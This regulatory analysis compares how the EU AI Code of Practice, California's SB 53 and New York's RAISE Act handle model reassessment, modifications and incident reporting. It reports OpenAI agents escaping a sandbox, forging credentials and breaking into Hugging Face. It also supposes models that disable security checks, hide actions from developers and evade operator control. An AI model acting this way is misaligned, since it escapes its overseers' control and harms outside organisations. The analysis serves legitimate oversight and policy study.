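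In the third draft, published the following month, the drafters dropped the fixed cycle for re-evaluating models, saying they preferred "more flexible trigger criteria" to avoid creating unnecessary work. Signatories would instead have updated a Model Report after a material change, such as a serious incident or a major improvement in testing methods. The drafters cited stakeholder feedback for their revisions to this part of the Code but did not say whose.

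The final Code is a compromise. It brought back the six-month interval, but only for a signatory's most capable models and with the three exemptions. It also set the interval for framework assessments at 12 months, instead of the six months Microsoft had opposed.

Bitkom (2025), a German association of technology companies, welcomed the final Code as simpler than the early drafts, but still criticised its review duties as extensive and vaguely worded and called for much less bureaucracy. These two complaints, which were not specifically about review intervals, are hard to satisfy together. A fixed date is precise but creates paperwork even when nothing has changed. Relying instead on a general test such as "materially undermined" avoids that paperwork but leaves companies to work out what the test means.

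### Are fixed dates worth having?

The speed of AI progress is the most obvious argument for short intervals. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), both estimate that the length of task the best models can complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows about 1.7-fold in three months, 2.8-fold in six and 8-fold in twelve. Even at METR's slower estimate for 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months, it would grow about 1.8-fold in six months and 3.3-fold in twelve.

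However, these figures compare each new generation of models with the last. An unchanged model does not become eight times more capable in a year. The figures therefore support frequent reviews of a company's framework, which must suit its newest models, more than frequent reassessments of an old model.

Twelve months looks like a long time between framework assessments. Suppose a company's best model can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours. After a year of growth at the faster rate, its successor could complete tasks that take 128 hours, or sixteen working days. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are not hard enough. If the company relies on similar tests, they could become unreliable before its next yearly assessment. The Code reduces this problem by requiring the company to look 12 months ahead, and to act sooner if its framework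 stops being adequate.

The same figures support the states' quarterly interval for summaries of internal-use risk assessments, since a developer may use its newest models internally before anyone else has them. But the interval does not ensure that the developer makes any such assessments.

The best argument for reassessing an older model on fixed dates is that doing so can catch slow changes. Suppose that at release, testers get past a model's safety filter in 2% of attempts. As users share tips, the rate rises by one percentage point a month, reaching 8% after six months. Staff who compare each month only with the one before may never see a reason to act, even though the filter now fails four times as often as it did at release. A reassessment on a fixed date would make them compare the current rate with the original one.

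In principle, the Code's general test also covers a change in users, because the test concerns the original justification rather than last month's results. A fixed review date helps in case staff don't notice the change. However, the exemption for unchanged models removes that date when the users have changed but the model has not, a case the Code's second draft would have covered.

The case against fixed dates is also reasonable. If neither the model nor the way people use it has changed, the company may learn little from a full reassessment. Two rounds of new tests a year, at 20 business days each, would take about 40 of roughly 250 working days. The specialists who run them might do more good by examining a new model. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. A deadline can also tempt staff to hold back a worrying result until the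 next report is due, although the Code would still require them to act within a reasonable time.

A short written statement could meet much of this objection. The third draft required signatories to explain in an updated Model Report, where applicable, why they had concluded that there was no material change and no need for further assessment. The final Code does not expressly require such an explanation from a signatory that skips an update. If signatories had to provide one every six months for each exempt model, with current figures for how well its safeguards were working, they would have to look for slow changes without repeating every test. Some companies would probably copy their previous statement, but the AI Office could question outdated figures more easily than no statement at all.

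The state laws have a different weakness. They require a review every year but specify almost nothing about what it must cover. Requiring one every six months would give California and New York twice as many reviews, but the states would learn little more about the models unless they also specified what a review must cover.

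## When has a model changed enough to need a new assessment?

Under the Code, a signatory must redo a model's risk assessment when a change materially undermines the signatory's reasons for accepting the risk. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model in Europe. California and New York require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the developer has to decide what that phrase means and whether to test the model again.

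### Which changes count under the Code?

Measure 7.6 covers material changes in a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances. Samwald and colleagues name three ways these can change: further post-training, access to more tools, and more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. Only post-training alters the model's parameters, so a company can have to reassess a model it has not retrained.

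A change in a model's propensities may not show up in its benchmark scores. Suppose a company trains its coding model to be more persistent, and the model starts switching off security checks that get in its way. Its programming score might stay the same, but the model would be more inclined to evade oversight, and the results of the company's original tests would no longer describe it accurately.

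Changes in how people use a model, or build it into other systems, are a separate ground for a new assessment. For example, a developer might sell a model as a writing assistant and later learn that electricity companies are using it to operate control-room software. The model is the same, but the developer may have accepted the risk because it assumed a person would read every answer. The developer must explain its assumptions about use and integration in the Model Report, so its staff can compare them with what customers are doing.

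A company can avoid some reassessments by testing changes before it makes them. Appendix 3 requires testers to match the model's expected use, including any integrations that the company has planned or considered. If a company tests its model with web access but first releases it without, it can probably add web access later and not need a new assessment. If it had tested only the model without web access, it would have no evidence about the version with it.

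Minor versions may also qualify as "similarly safe or safer" models, which exempts them from outside evaluation and some other requirements. For such comparisons, the Code's glossary treats each version as a separate model, so a new version can use its predecessor as the reference. Appendix 2 lets the company disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk. A point release that writes slightly better French should qualify, as long as the company has identified its risks and run the light tests.

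The company probably cannot keep using this route for one small update after another, because a reference model must normally have had a full assessment. If version 1.1 had only a reduced assessment, the company would have to compare version 1.2 with version 1.0, and the differences would add up.

### The assessment must come before the release

For most grounds, the signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its Model Report. But if a deliberate change to the model makes the update necessary, the signatory must complete both the full assessment and the updated report before putting that change on the market.

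Suppose a company called Fir wants to let its model run code on other computers, and concludes that this change would undermine its justification for accepting the risk of cyberattacks. Fir starts new tests on Monday 7 June 2027 and allows the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most tests, so the tests end on Friday 2 July. Management approves the updated report on Wednesday 7 July. Fir can release the change on Thursday 8 July.

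The AI Office may not see the report until after the release, because Fir has five business days from approval to deliver it, which gives it until Wednesday 14 July. If Fir uses the Code's extension of up to 15 business days, the change could be on sale for about a month before the AI Office receives the full report. The extension applies only to delivering the report, so Fir must still finish its assessment before 8 July.

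The rule has other limits. "The market" means the EU market, so Fir could release the change in the US first. The rule also applies only to a change "to a model". If Fir agreed to put its existing model on 200 million phones, that would be a change in use, and on a literal reading Fir would only have to update its report within a reasonable time. But the ground for changed use includes changes that "will" happen, so Fir could have grounds for an update as soon as it signs the deal.

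Most importantly, the rule depends on Fir's own judgment. If Fir decides that the new tool does not materially undermine its justification, it can release the tool at once, without asking for permission or announcing that it has decided against a reassessment. A company facing a competitor's launch has an obvious reason to decide that a change is immaterial.

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

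SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define that phrase. A large developer must set out its own criterion in its framework, but smaller frontier developers do not need a framework and can decide case by case without publishing a criterion.

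It is unclear whether a developer's own criterion decides if a model has been substantially modified. Suppose a company's framework treats a model as substantially modified only if its score on some test doubles. The company could argue that the legislature left the decision to developers. The Attorney General could reply that the framework only has to describe how the company applies the phrase, and that the company cannot change the phrase's ordinary meaning. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger, because if developers had the final say, a company could choose a criterion that no model would ever meet.

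A court might also look at AB 2013, an earlier California law on training data, which defines the similar phrase "substantial modification" as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning. That definition would probably cover adding a major new tool. But the legislature did not repeat it in SB 53, and a developer could argue that the omission was deliberate.

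Even when a report is due, the developer may not have to carry out a new assessment. A large developer's report summarises the assessments its framework called for, and the framework may require new tests for every modified version or allow staff to rely on the original ones. If staff rely on the original tests, the report can summarise those again. The company would have to make clear that they concerned the earlier version, because presenting them as tests of the new one could be a materially misleading statement.

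The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act uses the same phrase and sets the same timing and contents for the report. New York frameworks must be detailed, so a vague criterion would be harder to defend there.

New York can also settle what counts as a substantial modification more easily than California, because defining an undefined term is a normal use of the DFS office's power to make rules. The office could, for example, adopt a rule that a model is always substantially modified when it gains the ability to run code. Developers might object that the Act lets them decide, but a rule setting a minimum would still leave the remaining cases to them.

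### Does a new version count as a new model?

In Europe, a company's later versions usually count as the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. Anything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

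The version number is therefore irrelevant. Suppose Fir uses 5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and sells the result as version 1. It then uses another 10^26 operations for reinforcement learning and sells that as version 2. The upgrade took twice as much computing power as the original, but the Commission would regard both versions as one model. If Fir instead started a new pre-training run, it would have a new model, even if it called the product version 1.1.

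The preliminary guidelines were much stricter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, they would have treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 operations. That is 0.006% of the compute originally used to pre-train Fir's model, so almost any serious update would have created a new model with its own paperwork. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that in the final guidelines the compute threshold applies only to other companies that modify the model.

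The second version of a model still needs assessment even if it counts as the same model as the first. The Commission expects providers to assess systemic risk continuously throughout a model's life, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. A signatory must also apply Measure 7.6 to the upgrade. Every new model needs a full assessment before release, but version 2 needs one only if the upgrade undermines the signatory's justification. It would be very hard to argue that an upgrade as large as Fir's did not do so.

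The broad definition could matter more for models released before 2 August 2025, which have until August 2027 to comply. A provider could argue that a version released in 2026 shares this later deadline if it comes from the same pre-training run as an older model. A signatory would be in a weak position to argue this because it has already agreed to follow the Code.

### What if another company changes the model?

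Many companies further train models developed by others, for instance on legal documents. The European Commission calls these companies downstream modifiers. It treats a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

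Suppose a developer trained a model using 6 × 10^25 operations, and a company called Juniper fine-tunes it. One third of the original training compute is 2 × 10^25 operations.

- If Juniper uses 5 × 10^24 operations, about 8% of the original, it is below the threshold and does not become a provider.
- If it uses 2.5 × 10^25, about 42%, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, including the duty to assess the risks.

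Developers often keep their training figures secret. If Juniper does not know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The smaller modification would then make Juniper a provider. Juniper therefore has good reason to ask the developer for the figure or make a reasonable estimate. The guidelines accept estimates with an error margin of up to 30%.

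The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the test and describes it as primarily forward-looking. It justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the original provider should still consider smaller modifications. The Code requires that provider to test whether its safeguards would withstand fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains a model to ignore them.

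Computing power is a poor guide to this danger, because training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less of it than teaching the model substantial new skills. Juniper could remove the safeguards while staying well below the one-third threshold. The guidelines leave some room to treat Juniper as a provider anyway, since the threshold is only "indicative" and a significant change in systemic risk is enough in principle. But the European Commission's FAQ describes the threshold more like a fixed rule, under which modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed it, and Juniper could reasonably rely on that description.

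It can also be unclear who made a modification. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its parameters. The guidelines say that control over the parameters may be an important factor, so the Commission might attribute such a modification to the developer. The developer would then be responsible for it as part of the original model's lifecycle.

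### How fine-tuning counts towards the state threshold

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no one-third rule, but further training can bring a model within their scope, because it counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Suppose a company called Hazel trains a model using 9 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold but below the American one, so Hazel can release the model without a transparency report under either state law. Hazel then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and makes the upgraded version a frontier model. Hazel must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys this version, however small the improvement. The statutes also cover developers who have only begun training a frontier model, so Hazel becomes a frontier developer when it starts the extra training intending to pass 10^26.

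The state laws are less clear about companies that modify someone else's frontier model. If Juniper uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune a model that another developer trained using 2 × 10^26, the resulting model is over the threshold. But the statutes define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Juniper has used only a hundredth of the required amount. The better reading is that Juniper is not a frontier developer. On that reading, a company could use 9 × 10^25 operations to modify this model and become a provider in Europe, but have no obligations under either state law.

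### Five changes under the three regimes

The table assumes that Fir has signed the EU Code, is a large developer under both state laws, and makes the first four changes itself. The state column shows what SB 53 requires now and what the RAISE Act will require from 1 January 2027.

| Change | Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A point release with higher scores | Full assessment before release if the improvement materially undermines the justification | Transparency report by deployment if the version is "substantially modified" |
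| Web or code tools added | Same rule; probably no new assessment if Fir's earlier tests covered the tools | Depends on Fir's criterion; Fir could argue that the model itself is unmodified |
| Tenfold rise in inference compute | Same rule; the Code names this as an example | Same argument for Fir; inference compute does not count towards 10^26 |
| A safeguard loosened | Full assessment before release if the justification relied on the safeguard | Unclear for a separate filter; report more likely if Fir retrained the model |
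| A third party's fine-tune | Fir reassesses within a reasonable time if this undermines its justification; the third party becomes a provider above one third of the original compute | Usually no report from either company |

Suppose Fir's model scored 20 out of 100 on a cyberattack test at release. Fir considers the risk unacceptable at 40 and has promised a safety margin of 10 points, so its justification is valid for scores up to 30. In its framework, Fir defines a model as substantially modified when further training raises this score by more than 10 points.

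The point release scores 23, which is within the margin, so Fir can probably keep its assessment under the Code. Under its own criterion, Fir does not need to publish a transparency report. With the new code tools, the original model scores 35. This is below 40 but leaves only half the promised margin, so Fir should complete a full assessment before adding the tools. The increase does not meet Fir's state criterion because it did not come from training.

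A tenfold rise in inference compute also leads to different results in Europe and America. If the original model now scores 44, Fir cannot release the change in Europe until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under its American framework, Fir still has not modified the model. The Attorney General could argue that customers are getting a substantially different product, whatever Fir calls it. But both statutes define a frontier model by its training, which helps Fir's case.

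Loosening a safeguard may not change the test score. Suppose customers complain that Fir's filter blocks harmless security work, and Fir adjusts it so that it stops 90% of dangerous requests instead of 99%, letting ten times as many through. If Fir relied on the filter when it accepted the risk, this change undermines its justification. The Code also treats a model with different safeguards as a different version. In the US, Fir could say that the filter is separate software and that the model is unchanged, but repeating the 99% figure from its existing transparency report would now be misleading.

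When the third party fine-tunes the model, Fir has made no deliberate change, so the rule about assessing before release does not apply to Fir. Fir must still reassess if, for example, it learns that the safeguards no longer work in a popular fine-tuned version. In the US, Fir has not deployed the modified version, and the third party is usually not a frontier developer. But if the fine-tuning takes place on Fir's own service, Fir does make the result available to the customer, and a large enough modification could require a transparency report from Fir.

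### Releases with late or missing reports

Two releases in spring 2025 show how developers have defended publishing a safety report late or not at all. Both came before the Code and SB 53, so neither company broke the rules described here.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, a short public report on the model, about three weeks later. TechCrunch reported that Google had said there was no report at first because the release was experimental, and that experts found the eventual report lacked key safety details.

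The label "experimental" would probably not excuse such a delay now. Under the AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's examples include building a model into a chatbot available on a website. SB 53 exempts a release to third parties whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have tried to rely on this exemption, but paying subscribers were using Gemini 2.5 Pro for ordinary work.

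OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, that reason would be valid only if OpenAI had used no more than 10^26 operations to train the model, because the statute defines frontier models by training compute rather than by comparison with a company's best model.

OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 was no more capable than its o3 model. This would be a better defence under the Code because it resembles the argument for a "similarly safe or safer" model. OpenAI would have to support it with light tests and explain in a Model Report why the two models were comparable. The AI Office would receive that report, but the public might still not see any of it.

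## Which incidents must be reported, and does a report force a reassessment?

The Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all require developers to report certain incidents to an authority, but only the Code can require a developer to reassess a model because of an incident. The incident triggers this duty, not the report, so a signatory may have to reassess a model even if it has reported nothing.

The regimes also differ on which incidents must be reported. The European definition covers many kinds of harm, including harm that a model causes indirectly, while the American one mostly requires physical injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents physically injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI probably had to report the attack in Europe, but whether it had to in California is debatable.

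### What counts as a reportable incident?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents". The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, quotes the definition in Article 3(49): "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms. These are:

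- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The draft guidance does not cover incidents reported under Article 55, so it leaves open how providers of general-purpose models should apply these words.

The Code sets a deadline for one more category, a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Article 3(49) does not mention such breaches, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A company could therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the four harms. The Code would then only shorten the deadline for some incidents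 that were already reportable. One could reply that signatories agreed to a separate category for breaches and must interpret the Code in light of its purpose. This reading seems better, because a serious breach can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone suffers lasting harm.

Samwald and colleagues do not require signatories to report a near miss on its own. For example, a signatory would not have to report that an agent working for an electricity company ordered a substation to shut down if an engineer canceled the order in time. If a serious incident happens later, the signatory must include in its report any connected patterns it found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

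SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the term "critical safety incident" and define it identically. It covers four cases:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

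Only the deception case can apply when no harm has occurred, so it is the closest American equivalent to a near miss. The table applies both definitions to some hypothetical events.

| Event | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| A model recommends the wrong dose of a drug and a patient dies | Yes | No |
| A model controlling a robot evades its operator's control and the robot breaks a worker's finger | Probably not, because the injury is minor | Probably yes |
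| The same robot kills the worker | Yes | Yes |
| A model rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity | Yes, if this breaches EU equality law | No |
| A model hides its actions from its developer during ordinary work, and staff catch it | No, but possibly a near miss | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The American definition is broader in at least one respect. Any bodily injury, such as the broken finger, is enough if a loss of control caused it, whereas Article 3(49) requires serious harm to health. However, neither state statute defines "loss of control".

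### How quickly must a developer report?

| Regime | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Code | Death | 10 days |
| Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
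| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
| SB 53, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |

The Code's reporting deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. They apply even if the signatory only suspects the connection "with reasonable likelihood", so it cannot wait for proof. The deadlines allow for exceptional circumstances.

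Suppose the robot described in the table kills the worker on Monday 1 March 2027, and the model's developer, Larch, learns of this at 9 a.m. that day. Larch must report to the DFS office in New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, to the AI Office by 11 March and to Cal OES by 16 March. If the model is still controlling similar robots and could kill someone else, Larch must also alert an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March.

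New York's wording makes it harder for a company to delay a report by putting off a decision on how to classify the event. If Larch's staff have read the accident log and seen that the robot evaded its operator's control, the 72 hours have probably started, even if the company's lawyers have not yet classified the event. In California, Larch could argue that it "discovers" a critical safety incident only when it recognises the event as one. The Attorney General could answer that a company discovers an incident when it learns the facts.

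The regimes differ more after the first report. Under the Code, a signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report covers basics such as the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed. The signatory must keep its records for at least five years.

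The Commission published a reporting template in early November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies some reason to report doubtful cases, although the firm says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

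### How an incident leads to a reassessment under the Code

The Code gives serious incidents and near misses as examples of grounds for reassessment. It is unclear whether a signatory must reassess after every such event, or only after one that materially undermines its justification for accepting the model's risks.

The wording gives some support to the stricter reading. For early framework reviews, the Code's example covers only incidents and near misses that are "likely to indicate" that a model's risks are unacceptable. For Model Reports, the example says only that incidents or near misses "have occurred". The drafters could have included the same limit there but did not.

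However, the strict reading could require a full assessment after events that a company had already allowed for. Suppose Larch estimated in its Model Report that its model would cause about two serious accidents a year through faulty industrial advice, and explained why it considered this acceptable. If one accident happens in the first year, for the reason Larch expected, it does not weaken that justification. A company with millions of users might also never finish an assessment if it had to repeat the whole process after every near miss.

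On the more workable reading, a signatory must examine every serious incident it learns of, but must carry out a full assessment only if the incident casts material doubt on the signatory's justification. This reading fits the Code's continuous checks, which can lead to either a broader assessment or a full one. Larch would have to do more if the accident had a cause Larch had not considered, or if there were six accidents instead of two.

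Commitment 9, on incident reporting, links incidents to the risk assessment in two further ways. A signatory must investigate the causes and effects of a serious incident "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment". An incident also counts as resolved only when the signatory has adopted measures to rectify the harm, where possible, and to "assess and mitigate systemic risks related to it". If Larch repaired the robot's software but never considered whether the same fault could cause a larger accident, the incident would remain unresolved and Larch would have to keep sending reports every four weeks. The assessment required here could be narrower than a full one, since it need only cover risks related to the incident.

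An incident can also affect companies that had nothing to do with it. The Code's grounds include events involving a "similar model", meaning one that the signatory assumes, based on the public and private information available to it, has materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. That model may belong to a competitor. If Larch's model killed someone by ignoring a command to stop, another developer with a similar model would have to consider whether its own would do the same, though only Larch would have to report the death.

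### What follows a report in California or New York?

Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report". The DFS office must review the reports it receives and may pass them to other government bodies. From 2028 it must also publish anonymised information about the reports in its annual report. The reporting section does not require the developer to investigate the cause, send a final report or reassess the model.

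SB 53 also makes amended reports optional. Under either law, Larch could report the worker's death in a few sentences, leave its risk assessment unchanged and still comply with the reporting rules.

A large developer must do more only if it has promised to in its framework. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

New York could also adopt stricter follow-up rules through a federal standard. The DFS office may let developers meet the state's reporting duty by complying with a designated federal standard that is equivalent or stricter. If that standard required a root-cause analysis, developers that chose to rely on it would have to provide one.

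### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had disabled some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI gives these dates:

- On 8 July, agents got around the controls and reached the internet.
- From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems.
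- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by its agents.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking the agents to the attack and informed Hugging Face.
- On 21 July, it disclosed the connection publicly.

The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of them used an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

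OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore does not check OpenAI's account of when it learned of the attack, the date that determines the deadlines.

The table gives the deadlines that would have applied if the attack met each definition. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, so its dates are hypothetical.

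| Rule | Counting from 19 July | Counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 22 July | 23 July |
| Code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 24 July | 25 July |
| Code, serious harm to property, 15 days | 3 August | 4 August |
| SB 53, 15 days | 3 August | 4 August |

For the attack on Hugging Face, 20 July is the better start date for the five-day reporting period, because OpenAI says that nothing connected the 19 July alert to that attack. But the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems. If that break-in was a serious breach in its own right, its reporting period probably began on 19 July.

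### Did the attack meet the European definition?

The attack fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. If the breach also had to cause one of the harms in Article 3(49), the most plausible would be serious harm to property. That would depend on whether copied code and data count as property, and on how much the repairs cost.

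It is also disputed whether the rules cover a model that is being tested. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that Article 55's duties apply only once a company has placed a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with its research model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that this raised the same question about models that escape a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

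GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement weakens OpenAI's best objection to reporting the attack. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production system, and another copied data from a private dataset. OpenAI could say that these agents lacked the commercial product's safeguards, but the Code's glossary treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model. Signatories must also track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also argues that the attack was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. If only the research model had taken part, the case for a report would have been much weaker.

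### Did it meet the American definition?

The cases that require death or bodily injury do not apply. The case on catastrophic risk probably does not either, because nothing suggests that the attack caused more than $1 billion in damage. The thresholds in the definition of catastrophic risk would be almost meaningless for reporting if, as one could argue, a risk could "materialise" in part and a smaller attack by an unsupervised model were enough.

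The remaining case, deception, has several conditions. The agents used forged credentials inside OpenAI's systems and communicated through a channel staff had not intended them to use. Both could count as deceptive techniques that subverted OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to complete their task. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *Common Dreams*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raised a related objection to terms such as "loss of human control" for a system that was pursuing a task with tools its developer had given it.

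These objections are not decisive, because the statutes refer to deceptive techniques without requiring malice. A forged credential is false regardless of the agent's purpose. OpenAI's better argument is that these techniques fooled software rather than people, and that the attack on Hugging Face itself was not "against the frontier developer".

The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. It applies only to a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure whether models could exploit software flaws, and says the agents' escape was unintended.

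The remaining condition is that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. An autonomous attack on a real company is strong evidence that a model could carry out a more damaging one. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. This is relevant to the risk from those products, but SB 53 also covers risks from developing and using a model internally. Overall, there is a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the attack in California, but it depends on a broad reading of "deceptive techniques".

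### What did OpenAI report and reassess?

A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The confirmation came three days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the notification was within the five-day limit. The spokesperson gave no details, so the public cannot tell whether it contained everything the Code requires in a first report. If it did and OpenAI sent it on 23 July, the next report was due by 20 August. If OpenAI considered the incident resolved on 26 August, when it published its findings and a plan for preventing similar incidents, its final report was due by 25 October.

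It does not appear to be publicly known whether OpenAI reported the attack to Cal OES. SB 53 exempts such reports from public-records requests.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The coverage mentions no claim that OpenAI failed to report under SB 53. OpenAI may have reported the attack, or Bonta may have preferred other grounds. He wants the court to order OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure test environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026), neither of which would in itself be a new risk assessment.

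In September Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, joined the lawmaker who wrote Illinois's law in asking AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that outsiders would verify. They said the pact should not replace government action, which they expected to move more slowly than the technology, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

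Under the Code, OpenAI had to consider whether the attack undermined its justification for accepting the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could argue that the research model did most of the damage and that the commercial product has stronger safeguards. But a serious incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol had occurred, and agents working together had achieved something OpenAI called unprecedented. OpenAI probably had to do a full assessment unless its Model Report had already allowed for this. Twenty business days of new tests starting on 21 July would have ended on 17 August, so an updated report in late August would have been reasonably prompt.

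There also appears to be no public record of whether OpenAI carried out this assessment. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the research model. Its plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment (making models act as intended) and incident response. These steps reduce the risk of another escape, but they do not show whether the earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol was still sound.

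The Code's rule on similar models also required OpenAI to take the attack into account when it assessed later models. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model regained administrator access to a system inside OpenAI. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, although OpenAI had trained the two differently.

### Were the earlier warning signs near misses?

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its agents were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 26 May, agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to agents in a cybersecurity test but decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control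 of an internal service. They shut the service down and fixed some flaws, and testing resumed on 7 July.

The events of late May look like a near miss, because agents with unauthorised internet access could have attacked another company. OpenAI did not have to report a near miss, but it may have had grounds to reassess any released model similar to those involved. Tests that started on 27 May and took 20 business days would have ended on 23 June, 18 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. They might have shown how readily the agents looked for ways out.

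A full assessment begun on 5 July would have come too late to prevent the attack six days later. Only a faster measure, such as suspending the tests, could have prevented it. If the compromise that staff found on 5 July was itself a serious cybersecurity breach, and staff already knew agents had caused it, OpenAI should have reported it by 10 July, the day before the attack began. OpenAI could answer that the damage was confined to an internal service, which it took offline the same day.

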